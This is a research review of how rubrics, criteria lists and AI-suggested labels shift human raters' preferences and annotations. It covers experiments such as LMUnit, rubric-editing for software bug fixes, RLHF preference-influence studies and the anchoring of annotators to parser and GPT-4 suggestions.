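| Weights implied by the rubric | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
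| Answer A's scores | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Answer B's scores | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

With the rater's own weights, A scores 0.54 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.71 and B scores 0.30 + 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.64. A wins by 0.07. With the rubric's weights, A scores 0.46 and B scores 0.82, so A loses by 0.36. Between these extremes, A's lead changes in a straight line:

lead = 0.07 − 0.43λ

It reaches zero at λ = 0.07/0.43, or about 0.16. A rater who moves only a sixth of the way toward the rubric will prefer B. Where the preference flips, accuracy still has a weight of about 0.53, so the rater could honestly report that accuracy matters more than everything else combined. An interviewer who asked about priorities might find nothing unusual.

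Verdicts flip most easily in close comparisons. If A's original lead were 0.02 and its deficit under the rubric's weights were still 0.36, the verdict would flip at about λ = 0.05. Reversing a larger lead takes a larger λ, and if the same answer wins under both sets of weights, no value of λ between 0 and 1 can change the result. A rubric could therefore shift every rater's weights and still leave most verdicts unchanged.

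The layout of the rubric matters too. Suppose its designer groups the five items under three headings and the rater starts by weighting each heading one third, as the model from 2007 implies. A then loses by about 0.23 under the starting weights, and the preference flips at λ = 0.23 instead of 0.16. Point values could match the rater's own weights exactly, with 6 points for the accuracy item, 1.5 for each completeness item and 0.5 for each format item. Any score computed from those points would then reflect the rater's weights. An overall preference might still shift if raters are influenced by the number of lines devoted to each concern rather than by the points.

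The example assumes a value for λ, which only tests with people rating model outputs can measure. It also assumes that the list changes the weights but not how the rater scores each quality. In practice, a rater who has to check two separate format items may notice flaws they would otherwise have missed, and lower the format score itself.

### Asking for reasons

Scoring against criteria also makes people judge more analytically, which can change their preferences even if nobody supplies a list. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students taste and rate strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Some students first analyzed why they liked or disliked each jam, and their ratings agreed less with the experts' than those of students who only tasted. The correlation with the experts was 0.55 for the students who only tasted, according to Neuroscience Marketing's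 *Paralysis of Analysis*, and 0.11 for those who analyzed their reasons, according to Culture Making's *Thinking too much about strawberry jam*.

The second experiment is closer to rubric scoring. In it, 243 students chose college courses. Some analyzed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course, much as a rater goes through a list of criteria. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler think the two tasks do harm in different ways. Analyzing reasons draws attention to considerations that are easy to put into words but not very important. Evaluating many attributes makes the options seem more alike, because each has some strengths and some weaknesses.

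The jam study is weak evidence against criteria in general. The experts who set the standard were trained tasters, and they too had scored the jams on a list of characteristics. Analysis may mainly harm the judgments of people who don't know which characteristics matter. The kind of task also matters. McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that giving reasons made people worse at predicting how much others would like an advertisement but better at estimating uncertain quantities. By that logic, criteria should help a rater more in checking a tax calculation than in choosing the funnier of two poems.

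Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) point out that a changed attitude is not necessarily harmful and might be better informed. Their evidence of harm was that students who had thought about their reasons were later less satisfied with what they had chosen. This mechanism differs from anchoring because the students came up with their own reasons, so nothing pulled them toward another person's view. A model-written rubric could combine the two effects by making raters more analytical and supplying the considerations they analyze.

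### Lists as a remedy

One reason to give raters a list is that people often forget relevant criteria when they work without one. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to write down every objective relevant to choosing a business school. The students then saw a master list of 28 objectives, ticked those that mattered to them, and matched the ticked items to what they had written. On average, the 62 students with usable answers ticked 13.6 objectives but had written down only 6.0 of them beforehand.

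The forgotten objectives were often important. When the students ranked their objectives, 71% had missed at least one of their own top five. In a second study, 70 executive MBA students ranked theirs about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had written unprompted, and 35% had missed their most important objective.

More time did not solve the problem. In a third study, 28 students choosing a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives and received a reminder partway through. They still missed an average of 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked on a list. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the importance of the forgotten objectives at 6.8 on average, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had remembered. The gaps may be underestimates, because students were generous in matching their own words to the list. One treated "provides an enjoyable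 environment" as equivalent to "helps me make good networking contacts".

Schuman and Scott's results raise the objection that people will call almost anything important if it appears on a list. Bond and colleagues partly addressed this by adding a bogus objective, mentoring other employees, to the items that the internship students rated. It received only 2.9 out of 9, so the students were not endorsing everything they saw. Still, this check used only one item and a small sample. Bond and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test whether forgetting objectives leads to worse decisions.

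They found a similar pattern outside the classroom. One of them had interviewed 12 executives at Seagate, a maker of disk drives, about the goals of its new software company. The executives agreed that the combined list of 39 specific objectives represented what they wanted to achieve, but on average each had mentioned about 14 of them, or 36%.

These lists had two advantages over a typical model-written rubric. They came largely from people who faced the same kind of decision, and participants could ignore any item. A rater who has to score every criterion in a model's draft cannot skip the ones that seem irrelevant.

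In a follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) sorted the objectives from the earlier studies into four categories to see what people forget. People tended to list several objectives from one category and almost none from another. In one study, participants thought of 2.60 objectives on average in their best category and 0.58 in their worst, compared with 1.84 and 1.36 if categories had made no difference. People seem to get stuck on one aspect of a decision, and a good list can remind them of the others.

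A partial list, however, can lead people to overlook other criteria. In an experiment with 158 MBA students, some saw four sample objectives before writing their own. When later shown a master list, they recognized an average of 10.8 relevant objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 among students who started with a blank page. Memory researchers call this part-list cueing, in which seeing some items from a set makes the others harder to recall. Part of the difference could be an artifact, because the master list included the four samples, and students who did not count them as their own would have appeared to miss them. But the samples clearly did not help, and students who saw them did not list significantly more objectives than the others, even after adjusting for the four they were given.

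When people see a list therefore matters, and Bond and colleagues recommend that they write down their own objectives before consulting a template. They also tested ways of getting 295 students to add to their lists on a second attempt. Students who were only asked to review their lists added 0.55 objectives on average. Those told that most people miss more than half of their important objectives added 2.77, and those also asked for at least nine more added 4.87. The students rated the additions just as important as their original objectives.

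## Do per-item criteria change which answer people prefer?

The most direct test would show raters the same pairs of answers and randomly give each rater a model-written rubric, a human-written rubric or no rubric. No published experiment appears to have done this. Zhang and colleagues came closest with a small test in which two annotators did much worse with Gemini's rubrics than with human-written ones, but they did not test annotators without a rubric. Other researchers have varied parts of this design, such as whether raters have criteria, whose criteria they use, or what question they answer. Their results show that criteria can change many verdicts, at least when the choice is close, but in most of these studies people wrote the criteria.

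### Choosing with and without criteria

The best comparison of raters with and without per-item criteria comes from *LMUnit* (Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues, December 2024), in which 15 experienced annotators chose between two answers to each of 20 queries. One group just picked the answer they preferred. A second group first assessed each answer against a general five-point specification of quality. A third group first answered yes-or-no questions specific to the query, which the researchers call unit tests. Four experienced annotators had written four to eight of these tests per query, to check that answers were accurate and kept to the retrieved documents.

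| | Preference only | General specification | Tests for each query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | 71% | 80% | 86% |
| Kappa | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Queries with a unanimous choice | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Queries with a nearly even split | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The numbers are consistent with groups of five raters, and with "agreement" meaning the average share who chose the more popular answer. Five people choosing at random would average about 69% on that measure, so the group without criteria agreed hardly more than chance. Either the answers were about equally good, or the raters cared about different things. The tests would probably have changed fewer choices if one answer in each pair had been clearly better.

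The table also gives a rough lower limit on how many choices the tests changed. Each group made 100 choices (five raters on 20 queries). The less popular answers got 29 of them in the first group and 14 in the third. If the groups were otherwise alike, the tests changed at least 15 choices in 100. They may have changed many more if they also reversed which answer was more popular on some queries, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues don't report whether that happened. With five people in each group, some of the difference could also come from who was in it.

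In 89% of cases, raters who had completed the tests chose the answer that passed the most tests. The researchers take this as further evidence that the tests guided the choices, but the figure is hard to interpret on its own. An accurate answer would tend to pass more tests, and raters would tend to prefer it even if they never saw the tests. Raters may also have picked a favorite early and then judged it generously on each test, which education researchers call a halo effect.

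We would also need to know how often the first group chose the same winners, and that figure is missing. It can't have been much above 71%, because only 71% of that group's choices went to the more popular answers. So there was probably some pull toward the answers that passed more tests.

The study shows that per-item criteria guide raters' choices, but people wrote the tests, so it doesn't show that a model's criteria would do the same. Higher agreement also doesn't necessarily mean better choices, and the study doesn't show whether raters would follow a bad criterion as readily as a good one.

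Saad-Falcon and colleagues also asked 16 researchers and engineers to compare an ordinary model judge with LMUnit, a model that scores answers on such tests. With LMUnit, participants recorded an average of 10.8 attributes of the answers and 7.4 kinds of error, compared with 4.2 and 3.2 with the ordinary judge. A tool that displays a list of checks will naturally give people more to write down, but participants also rated the attributes and errors from LMUnit as more important. This may be because the tests identified more important things, or because items seemed important when they were on the list, as in the survey experiments on national problems.

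### The same rater with another rubric

Another kind of test has the same people judge the same items with two rubrics. Three of the Google researchers behind *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* did this with 52 automatically generated fixes for five software bugs. Every fix made the failing test pass, but a fix can do that without solving the underlying problem. Each researcher wrote a rubric for each bug, used it to mark the fixes valid or invalid, and then judged the same fixes with a colleague's rubrics.

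| Verdicts compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two raters, each using their own rubrics | 0.19 to 0.39 |
| One rater, using their own rubrics and a colleague's | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Two raters, using the same rubrics | 0.53 to 0.84 |

Two people using the same rubrics agreed with each other more than one person using two different sets of rubrics agreed with themselves. The raters had disagreed about the root causes of bugs and about whether a fix could include unnecessary changes. A single rubric line about unnecessary changes can determine the verdict on a fix that otherwise works.

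No one judged the fixes twice with the same rubrics, so the figures include an unknown amount of ordinary inconsistency. Switching rubrics had little effect if raters repeating the task with the same rubrics would agree with their own earlier verdicts at a kappa of only 0.5, but a large effect if they would reach 0.9. As in Zhang and colleagues' test, the raters were supposed to apply the rubric in front of them, so a changed verdict doesn't show that a rater's own opinion changed.

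### Rubric scores and plain preferences

Experts can also rank answers differently when they score them with a rubric than when they choose between them. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks, using prompts meant to produce three levels of quality. Practicing attorneys then made 1,530 choices between pairs of answers and gave 1,539 scores using rubrics that legal experts had written for each task.

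The choices favored the answer meant to be better 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the rubric scores. After the researchers combined the judgments for each task, the ranking from the choices had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the ranking from the rubric scores. Combining about 50 judgments per task cancels much of the random error, so choices that were individually right only two-thirds of the time could still produce an accurate ranking. Choosing also took less than half as long as scoring with the rubric.

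The intended order is an imperfect standard because it is based on the prompts rather than an independent measure of quality. If the prompts for better answers also produced longer ones, a preference for length could explain part of the advantage. The result still complicates LMUnit's finding that criteria made raters more consistent. Here, rubrics written and reviewed by experts seem to have missed distinctions that attorneys could make without them.

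Yang and colleagues compared rubric scores with preferences, so their data don't show whether scoring changed what any attorney preferred. An attorney could score one memo higher and still prefer to send the other to a client. In LMUnit, raters made their own choice after completing the tests, which is closer to the question here. A study could measure both whether scores match preferences and whether scoring changes preferences by collecting a rubric score and a free choice from each rater, along with choices from people who had no rubric.

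### Changing the information, the training or the question

Researchers can also shift people's stated preferences without giving them a list of criteria. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this because they wanted to bring people's choices closer to the assumption that RLHF makes about how people choose. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on those choices.

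Participants compared short paths that a vehicle took across a grid. In one version of the game, each move loses 1 point, each coin earns 1, and reaching the destination earns 50. Suppose one path makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins, while another makes three moves straight toward it. The first has the higher score so far, called its partial return (−1 compared with −3). The second reflects better decisions because it brings the vehicle closer to the 50 points, so it has lower regret, the amount by which a path falls short of the best possible play.

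Everyone learned the game's point values before comparing paths. The researchers then tried three interventions: displaying each path's value under one of the rules, training people to use a rule, and rewording the question. The table shows how often people's choices matched the rule the researchers were promoting.

| Intervention | Rule promoted | Control group | Intervention group |
|---|---|---|---|
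| Displaying the values | Score so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the values | Best decisions | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Score so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Best decisions | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training in one game, testing in another | Score so far | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training in one game, testing in another | Best decisions | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | Score so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
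| Rewording the question | Best decisions | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the values had a large effect even though nobody told participants to use them. Participants saw a number for each path, which is more like seeing a model judge's score next to each answer than seeing a rubric. The groups had around 40 people each, compared with nine or ten in the other experiments.

The effect of training on preferences is less certain than it looks because the groups answered different questions. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while the group trained on the score so far was asked which path had the highest score so far. People can answer the second question correctly without preferring the path they name. In the first training experiment, participants later rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The average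 was 4.2 for the rule based on the score so far and 6.3 for the rule based on the best decisions. Many people therefore applied the first rule without fully believing in it, as a rater might with a questionable criterion.

Rewording the question, the simplest intervention, had the smallest effect. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices about 10 points toward the score so far. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect, probably because most people were already judging that way.

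Some of the interventions failed. Training people to judge by the best decisions did not carry over to a second game, where they found it harder to concentrate and work out the values than people who had learned the simpler rule. In a version where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with", hoping to draw attention to where each path was likely to lead. Choices instead moved significantly toward the rule about good decisions. Training people to use the score so far made their choices more uniform, but a system that learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly.

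The experiment used paths on a grid with known point values, and each intervention promoted a single rule. People judging a letter or a medical answer have no agreed points to start from, which could make them easier to influence or make them apply the criteria less consistently. Still, the experiment shows that the way researchers ask for a preference can change the answer even when everyone has learned the same values.

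What people hear about a model can also affect their ratings of it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six GPT and Claude models. They first read a page that described the model accurately, presented it as a more capable one, or presented it as a less capable one. Before using the model, people who read the inflated description rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who read the deflated one. The gap narrowed after three tasks but didn't close, even though the inflated group had, by design, used weaker models on average. The quality of people's work did not predict how their ratings changed.

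On the most open-ended task, inventing funny acronyms, people who had read the inflated description submitted text about twice as close to the model's wording as people who had read the deflated one. The first group may have trusted the model more, but the two groups had also used different models.

Morabito and colleagues' participants rated a whole model, not individual answers against criteria, and they believed they knew which model it was. Raters who compare anonymous answers have no description of the model to influence them. Still, the study raises the possibility that raters would follow a rubric more closely if told that an expert had approved it, although credibility did not explain the fault-tree results.

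### Criteria that change during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports that nine industry practitioners did not know what mattered until they read the answers, although a rubric written in advance assumes that people do. They used EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 suggests pass-or-fail criteria and the user edits them and marks sample outputs good or bad. Most worked on outputs from a model asked to extract up to three well-known names from a tweet and describe each one.

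As they graded, participants reinterpreted some criteria, changed which ones they used, and revised earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out what their criteria are. For example, the instructions said not to extract hashtags. A rater might think this instruction was clear until they saw an output that included a famous company the tweet mentioned only in a hashtag.

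Two participants chose to grade some outputs before seeing suggested criteria, and one of them found rules that weren't in the prompt. A participant who had not graded first thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

Fixing the rubric beforehand prevents drift. Raters cannot invent a criterion to justify an answer they already like, and everyone judges the first and last answers by the same standard. But a fixed rubric excludes concerns that become obvious only when someone reads an answer. In the health-post example, a rater might never have thought to write a criterion about pulling on the baby's head until an answer recommended it.

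Eight of the nine participants said that GPT-4's suggestions reflected the criteria they wanted. One participant was unhappy at first to receive seven suggestions, then deleted some and found nothing to add. The suggestions may have matched what participants needed, but only one participant wrote a criterion before asking for suggestions, so there is little evidence of what the others would have wanted on their own.

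But participants typically removed some suggestions and added one or two criteria. They usually kept EvalGen's choice of whether to check each criterion with ordinary code or a language model, even in the rare cases where that choice made no sense, such as using a language model to count words.

Criteria drift also makes anchoring harder to detect. If a rater's standards change after a few answers, the cause may be the rubric or something the rater learned from reading the answers. Comparing the rater's first and last judgments cannot separate these causes, but a comparison with a second group that reads the same answers in the same order without a rubric could.

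### Good drafts or anchored editors?

Experts who edit a model's draft could remove bad criteria and add missing ones before any rater sees them. The Google study of bug fixes contains an unusually detailed record of this work. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted rubrics for 50 bugs, using a description of each bug and the correct fix. One developer edited each draft and gave reasons for the changes, and another reviewed them. The researchers measured the size of each edit as

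normalized edit distance = characters inserted, deleted or replaced / characters in the draft

The developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts, but the median edit was only 14% of the text. The median draft was about 2,000 characters long, and the median change was 276 characters, perhaps two or three sentences. The largest edit was 70% of the draft.

The developers deleted material from 39 rubrics, modified 14 and added to only 3. The researchers conclude that the model's drafts tend to be too wordy rather than incomplete. This is a reasonable reading, especially since Gemini was given the correct fix. The main danger was that it would copy that fix too closely, and the developers loosened ten rubrics that would have rejected other valid solutions.

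The same record could also have come from anchored editors. An editor who accepted the model's idea of the problem would delete a few lines, correct some details and add almost nothing, because a missing requirement is easier to overlook than a needless one on the page. The mechanics who judged the fault tree overlooked missing items in the same way.

The developers' edits suggest that they did not simply defer to the model. They removed several of its requirements as unnecessary, including one that changes be minimal. Three raters later applied the edited rubrics to 115 fixes and disagreed on 34 of them, in nine cases about unnecessary changes. The researchers now propose a universal rule that would reject fixes with such changes, so this requirement, at least, was useful.

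The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. A model judge accepted 66% of the fixes that human raters considered valid when it used the unedited drafts, and 93% when it used the edited rubrics. Deleting a few words can have this effect if those words required one particular solution. However, the comparison favors the edited rubrics, because the human raters had used them to reach their verdicts. If the editors had kept a mistake from the draft, the raters and the judge could both have repeated it, and their agreement would have hidden it.

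Three kinds of data would help to show whether the drafts were good or the editors were anchored by them. The first is rubrics that experts write from scratch for the same bugs. If the edited rubrics contain nearly everything in these, the drafts were probably good. If the experts working alone often include requirements that the editors left out, the drafts probably narrowed the editors' view. Extra items in the edited rubrics are harder to interpret, since people working alone also forget things that matter to them. Someone who doesn't know where each item came from should judge whether it is necessary.

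Researchers could test this more directly by removing an essential requirement from a random half of the drafts and counting how often editors put it back. Suppose 80% of experts include the requirement when they write from scratch, but only 30% of editors restore it. Starting from the incomplete draft would then have lowered the inclusion rate by 50 percentage points, and the quality of the rest of the draft cannot explain that drop.

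Researchers could also give different editors different drafts for the same bug. If two drafts differ on ten requirements and the edited versions still differ on six, 60% of the difference remains. Some difference would remain even without anchoring, because experts write different rubrics even from scratch, as the three Google raters did. Researchers should therefore compare editors who received different drafts with editors who received the same one. Raters should then apply the resulting rubrics to the same fixes, because two rubrics with nearly identical wording can still lead to opposite verdicts.

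## Do raters adopt labels that a machine suggests?

A suggested label, also called a pre-annotation, is a machine's proposed answer that a rater can accept or correct, much as an editor can keep or change a model's draft. Studies of these labels usually include a comparison with unassisted rating, which most of the rubric experiments lack. People who see suggested labels tend to agree with the machine more than people who don't, but the difference ranges from slight to very large, and some of the labels they adopt are better than their own.

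### A test with 410 annotators

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowd workers produce over 7,000 annotations of recorded community conversations. The main dataset was 200 excerpts from New York discussions of COVID-19, with 20 possible labels such as "Employers" and "Mistrust or Skepticism". A second dataset had 200 excerpts from Boston and 41 possible labels. Annotators ticked every label that applied to an excerpt, and about five people labeled each excerpt in each condition.

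The control group saw the excerpt and the full set of labels. Other groups also saw the labels GPT-4 had chosen, in one of three formats: a line of text beginning "Suggested tags:", the same line beginning "Suggested tags from AI:", or highlighting on the suggested labels in the form. The researchers repeated the plain-text version with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B instead, and again with the Boston excerpts.

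They measured how many of the model's labels the annotators also gave:

overlap = |A ∩ H| / |A|

where A is the set of labels the model suggested for an excerpt and H is the set that enough annotators gave. If GPT-4 suggests four labels and most annotators give two of them plus one of their own, the overlap is 2/4, or 50%. The table shows the average overlap with GPT-4's labels on the New York excerpts.

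| Annotators who had to give the label | No suggestions | With suggestions, depending on format |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The highest rate of full consensus, 38%, came from the highlighted format. With Llama's suggestions, a majority of annotators gave 65% of Llama's labels.

Majority voting makes the effect look larger than the change in individual annotators. If each of five people independently has a 45% chance of giving a label, at least three of them will give it 41% of the time. If each person's chance rises to 70%, at least three will give it 84% of the time. In the data, the average annotator must have given between 30% and 54% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions, and between 65% and 78% with them. The ranges are wide because the researchers don't report how many labels only one or two people chose,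 but the average rose by at least 11 percentage points.

The suggestions did not save time. Annotators on the New York excerpts averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions, 66 with highlighted suggestions and about 78 with GPT-4's text suggestions, though the assisted groups also had to answer a short question about the suggestions' quality. The assisted annotators reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the community's concerns. About 12% of answers to test questions were wrong, with no significant difference between conditions. But nearly everyone had agreed on the test cases beforehand, so these questions would not show whether suggestions worsened judgment on ambiguous excerpts.

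The suggestions changed what the conversations seemed to be about. Annotators identified "Basing decisions on data" as a reason for health decisions in 4 of the 200 excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with GPT-4's text suggestions. A health department reading the labels made with suggestions would think data mattered much more to these speakers.

It is unclear which set is closer to the truth. The unassisted annotators had 20 labels to consider for every excerpt and probably overlooked some, and the suggestions may have reminded annotators of them. The two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with the unassisted crowd. This could mean that the models misapply the labels in the same way, or that the crowd's labels were noisy. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that crowd workers agreed with other human coders less than language models did,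 which makes a crowd baseline a weak standard of correctness.

### Scoring a model against labels it influenced

Schroeder and colleagues then treated the majority's labels as the correct answers and calculated how well each model had performed. They used F1, a common score for labeling tasks that combines two measures:

precision = labels given by both the model and people / all labels given by the model

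recall = labels given by both the model and people / all labels given by people

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 when the two sets of labels are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. Suppose a model gives the label "Employers" to 20 excerpts and people give it to 25, with 10 excerpts in common. Precision is 0.50 (10/20), recall is 0.40 (10/25), and F1 is about 0.44. Now suppose the people see the model's labels first and accept 8 more of them. They now label 33 excerpts, 18 of which the model also labeled. Precision rises to 0.90, recall to 0.55 and F1 to 0.68, although the model's labels have not changed.

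In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 across the New York labels was 0.47 against the unassisted annotators and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions. Llama's average was 0.44 against the unassisted annotators and 0.79 against those who had seen Llama's suggestions. The change was largest for the labels on which the model and the unassisted annotators disagreed most. GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82 for "Trust, Rapport, & Relationships", but stayed at 0.81 for discussion of a post-pandemic future, where the two already mostly agreed.

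If the suggestions reminded people of labels they had missed, the unassisted score of 0.47 was too low, and part of the increase to 0.79 corrected it. But a developer who had only the assisted labels could not tell how much of the 0.79 came from the model's influence.

### Telling raters that the suggestion came from AI

Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The text formats differed only in the words "from AI", and the overlap at the majority threshold was between 81% and 87% in every format. Annotators took 78.0 seconds per excerpt without the disclosure and 78.8 with it, and both groups found the suggestions about equally helpful. Some annotators who weren't told the source may have guessed it. Neither group learned how accurate the suggestions were, so knowing the source gave annotators little basis for deciding which ones to reject.

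Research on AI labels in other settings also suggests that disclosure has limited effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that AI labels made people consider content less accurate but had few wider effects. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), correct source labels added little to what people could already tell from the style of the advice. Incorrect labels did more harm, because people seemed to examine advice more carefully when it was labeled as AI advice and to defer more when it was labeled as expert advice. Presenting a model's suggestions as an expert's could therefore be worse than not naming a source. However, participants in the financial study only reported how far they would trust and rely on the advice, and a rater can distrust a model's suggestions in general but still accept most of the individual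 labels.

People's existing attitudes to AI may matter more than a disclosure does. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They told every participant that the figures came from AI. Participants who had expressed more skepticism about AI in a survey at least a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Skeptics may differ from other people in ways the survey didn't measure, so making annotators more skeptical might not improve their work.

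### Earlier studies with trained annotators

Computational linguists were correcting machine output by hand long before language models could label conversations. In the early 1990s, researchers building the Penn Treebank, a large collection of grammatically annotated English, found that correcting a program's tags was faster than tagging from scratch and gave more consistent and accurate results. Many later projects adopted the practice.

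In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested whether people's annotations are biased when they review a parser's output instead of starting from scratch. A parser is a program that identifies the grammatical relations between words. Five students with two months of training and several months of annotation experience worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student annotated from scratch, a second reviewed the first student's annotation, a third reviewed the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth reviewed the output of the RBG parser. Reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the annotation.

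This produced three versions of the supposedly correct answers. The table shows how well each parser agreed with each version, as the percentage of words for which both the relation and the partner word matched.

| Version used as the correct answers | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation, reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, reviewed | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output, reviewed | 84.4% | 87.9% |

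The two parsers were equally good by the human standard, but each appeared better than the other when the standard was made by correcting its own output. This anchoring occurred even though the review form was meant to prevent passive approval by requiring reviewers to delete a mark on each line where they accepted the parser's answer.

The fifth student, who had not worked on the sentence, then ranked the competing answers without knowing their source. Where the human version and the corrected Turbo version named different relations, the judges preferred the human one 61.5% of the time. There were only 439 such differences in nearly 7,000 words, so correcting Turbo's output instead of starting from scratch made the annotation worse by a net of about 100 words, or 1.4%. Turbo's measured accuracy on the same relations rose by about 4 percentage points, so the bias inflated the parser's score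 much more than it damaged the annotation.

Most of the damage came from mistakes that only one parser made. Judges preferred the human alternative 74% to 85% of the time when reviewers had approved an answer that only one parser gave, but 52% to 58% of the time when both parsers had given it.

Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, found no loss of quality in a similar task in Czech. Four annotators alternated between correcting a parser's output and working from scratch, and no one annotated the same text twice. Without other tools, they were 95.0% accurate when correcting the parser and 94.5% accurate when working from scratch. Agreement between annotators was slightly higher with the parser, and working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long. For a planned two-million-word project, the researchers estimated that the parser and their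 other tools would save about 2,000 hours per round of annotation.

The two results are fairly easy to reconcile. The Czech parser was about 91% accurate on text of the same kind, though somewhat less accurate under the new annotation rules, so its output had fewer errors for people to accept. Each accuracy figure also had a margin of error of about half a percentage point, so the study could have missed an accuracy loss of a point or less. Mikulová and colleagues acknowledge that the parser's output probably influenced the annotators' judgments, since agreement rose.

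In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019) studied a task on which even experts often disagree. Experts read students' written explanations of how they diagnosed a fictional patient or a pupil's behavioral problem, and marked passages in which the student proposed a hypothesis, gathered evidence, evaluated it or drew a conclusion. Five experts worked on the medical texts and four on the teaching texts. Some received suggestions from a fairly weak model, with F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.55 respectively, and were told to accept only what they would have marked anyway.

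The experts who saw suggestions accepted about 55% of them, and many of those they rejected were wrong only about where a passage began or ended. These experts agreed with the model more than the experts without suggestions did, by about 0.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In medicine, some of the difference remained after the suggestions stopped. The researchers call the bias negligible, partly because an expert with suggestions and one without agreed about as well as two experts without them. That conclusion is reasonable for this task, but each group had only two or three experts, so an effect this small is hard to separate from personal differences.

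### Labels that clinicians did not add

Suggestions can cause omission errors as well as commission errors. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, tested for both with 18 medical students and recent graduates, who annotated hospital notes. They selected each phrase that referred to a medical concept and matched it to one of more than 400,000 vocabulary entries. The abbreviation "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student.

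In the first stage, the clinicians selected the phrases themselves. Software then offered some clinicians ten possible matches for each phrase, and they could search for others. This cut the median time per phrase from 6 seconds to 3, and clinicians with the standard suggestions annotated 12% more phrases than those with none. They seemed to know when to distrust the software. They searched further 17% of the time when the right match was on the list, compared with 85% of the time on difficult phrases where the software had failed to find it.

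For one group, the researchers secretly removed the right match from the list for some phrases that the software normally handled well. This group searched 73% of the time on those phrases, compared with 82% on the difficult ones. They correctly annotated an average of 53% of those phrases, while the other groups averaged 76%. Some clinicians settled for a related term, such as "ultrasonography" for "echo" when the right match was "echocardiogram". Others decided that the vocabulary had no match. The clinicians' sense of when the software was reliable usually helped them, but it misled them when the software failed unexpectedly.

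In the second stage, the software selected many of the phrases as well as matching them. The clinicians still corrected wrong matches, but they were slightly more reluctant to reject phrases that should not have been selected, and they took less initiative in adding phrases the software had missed. They believed they had been thorough. Only three people worked without these suggestions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

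The contrast between the stages suggests that the effect depends on which part of the work the software takes over. The clinicians annotated more when they decided what needed a label and the software helped them find the label, but they became less likely to look for what the software had missed when it also decided what needed one.

### Suggested topics and the analysts' own lists

Writing a list of topics is closer to writing a rubric, because there is no fixed set of answers. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to identify the topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two worked alone at first, then combined their lists. The other two did the same but also received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and transcripts it had labeled.

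The experts without suggestions ended up with 27 topics, while those with suggestions had 12. Most of the second team's topics matched GPT-4's. When editing, they mainly grouped or removed its topics and seldom added new ones. They questioned its broad labels at first but grew more comfortable with them as they worked.

The gap between 27 and 12 topics exaggerates the effect, because much of it comes from how the teams merged their lists. The unassisted experts had individually listed 14 and 21 topics, with 8 in common, and they kept them all, for a total of 27. The assisted experts had listed 14 and 12, with 6 in common. Keeping everything would have given them 20, but they cut the list to 12. With two people on each team, the gap could also reflect their personal habits or the interviews they read.

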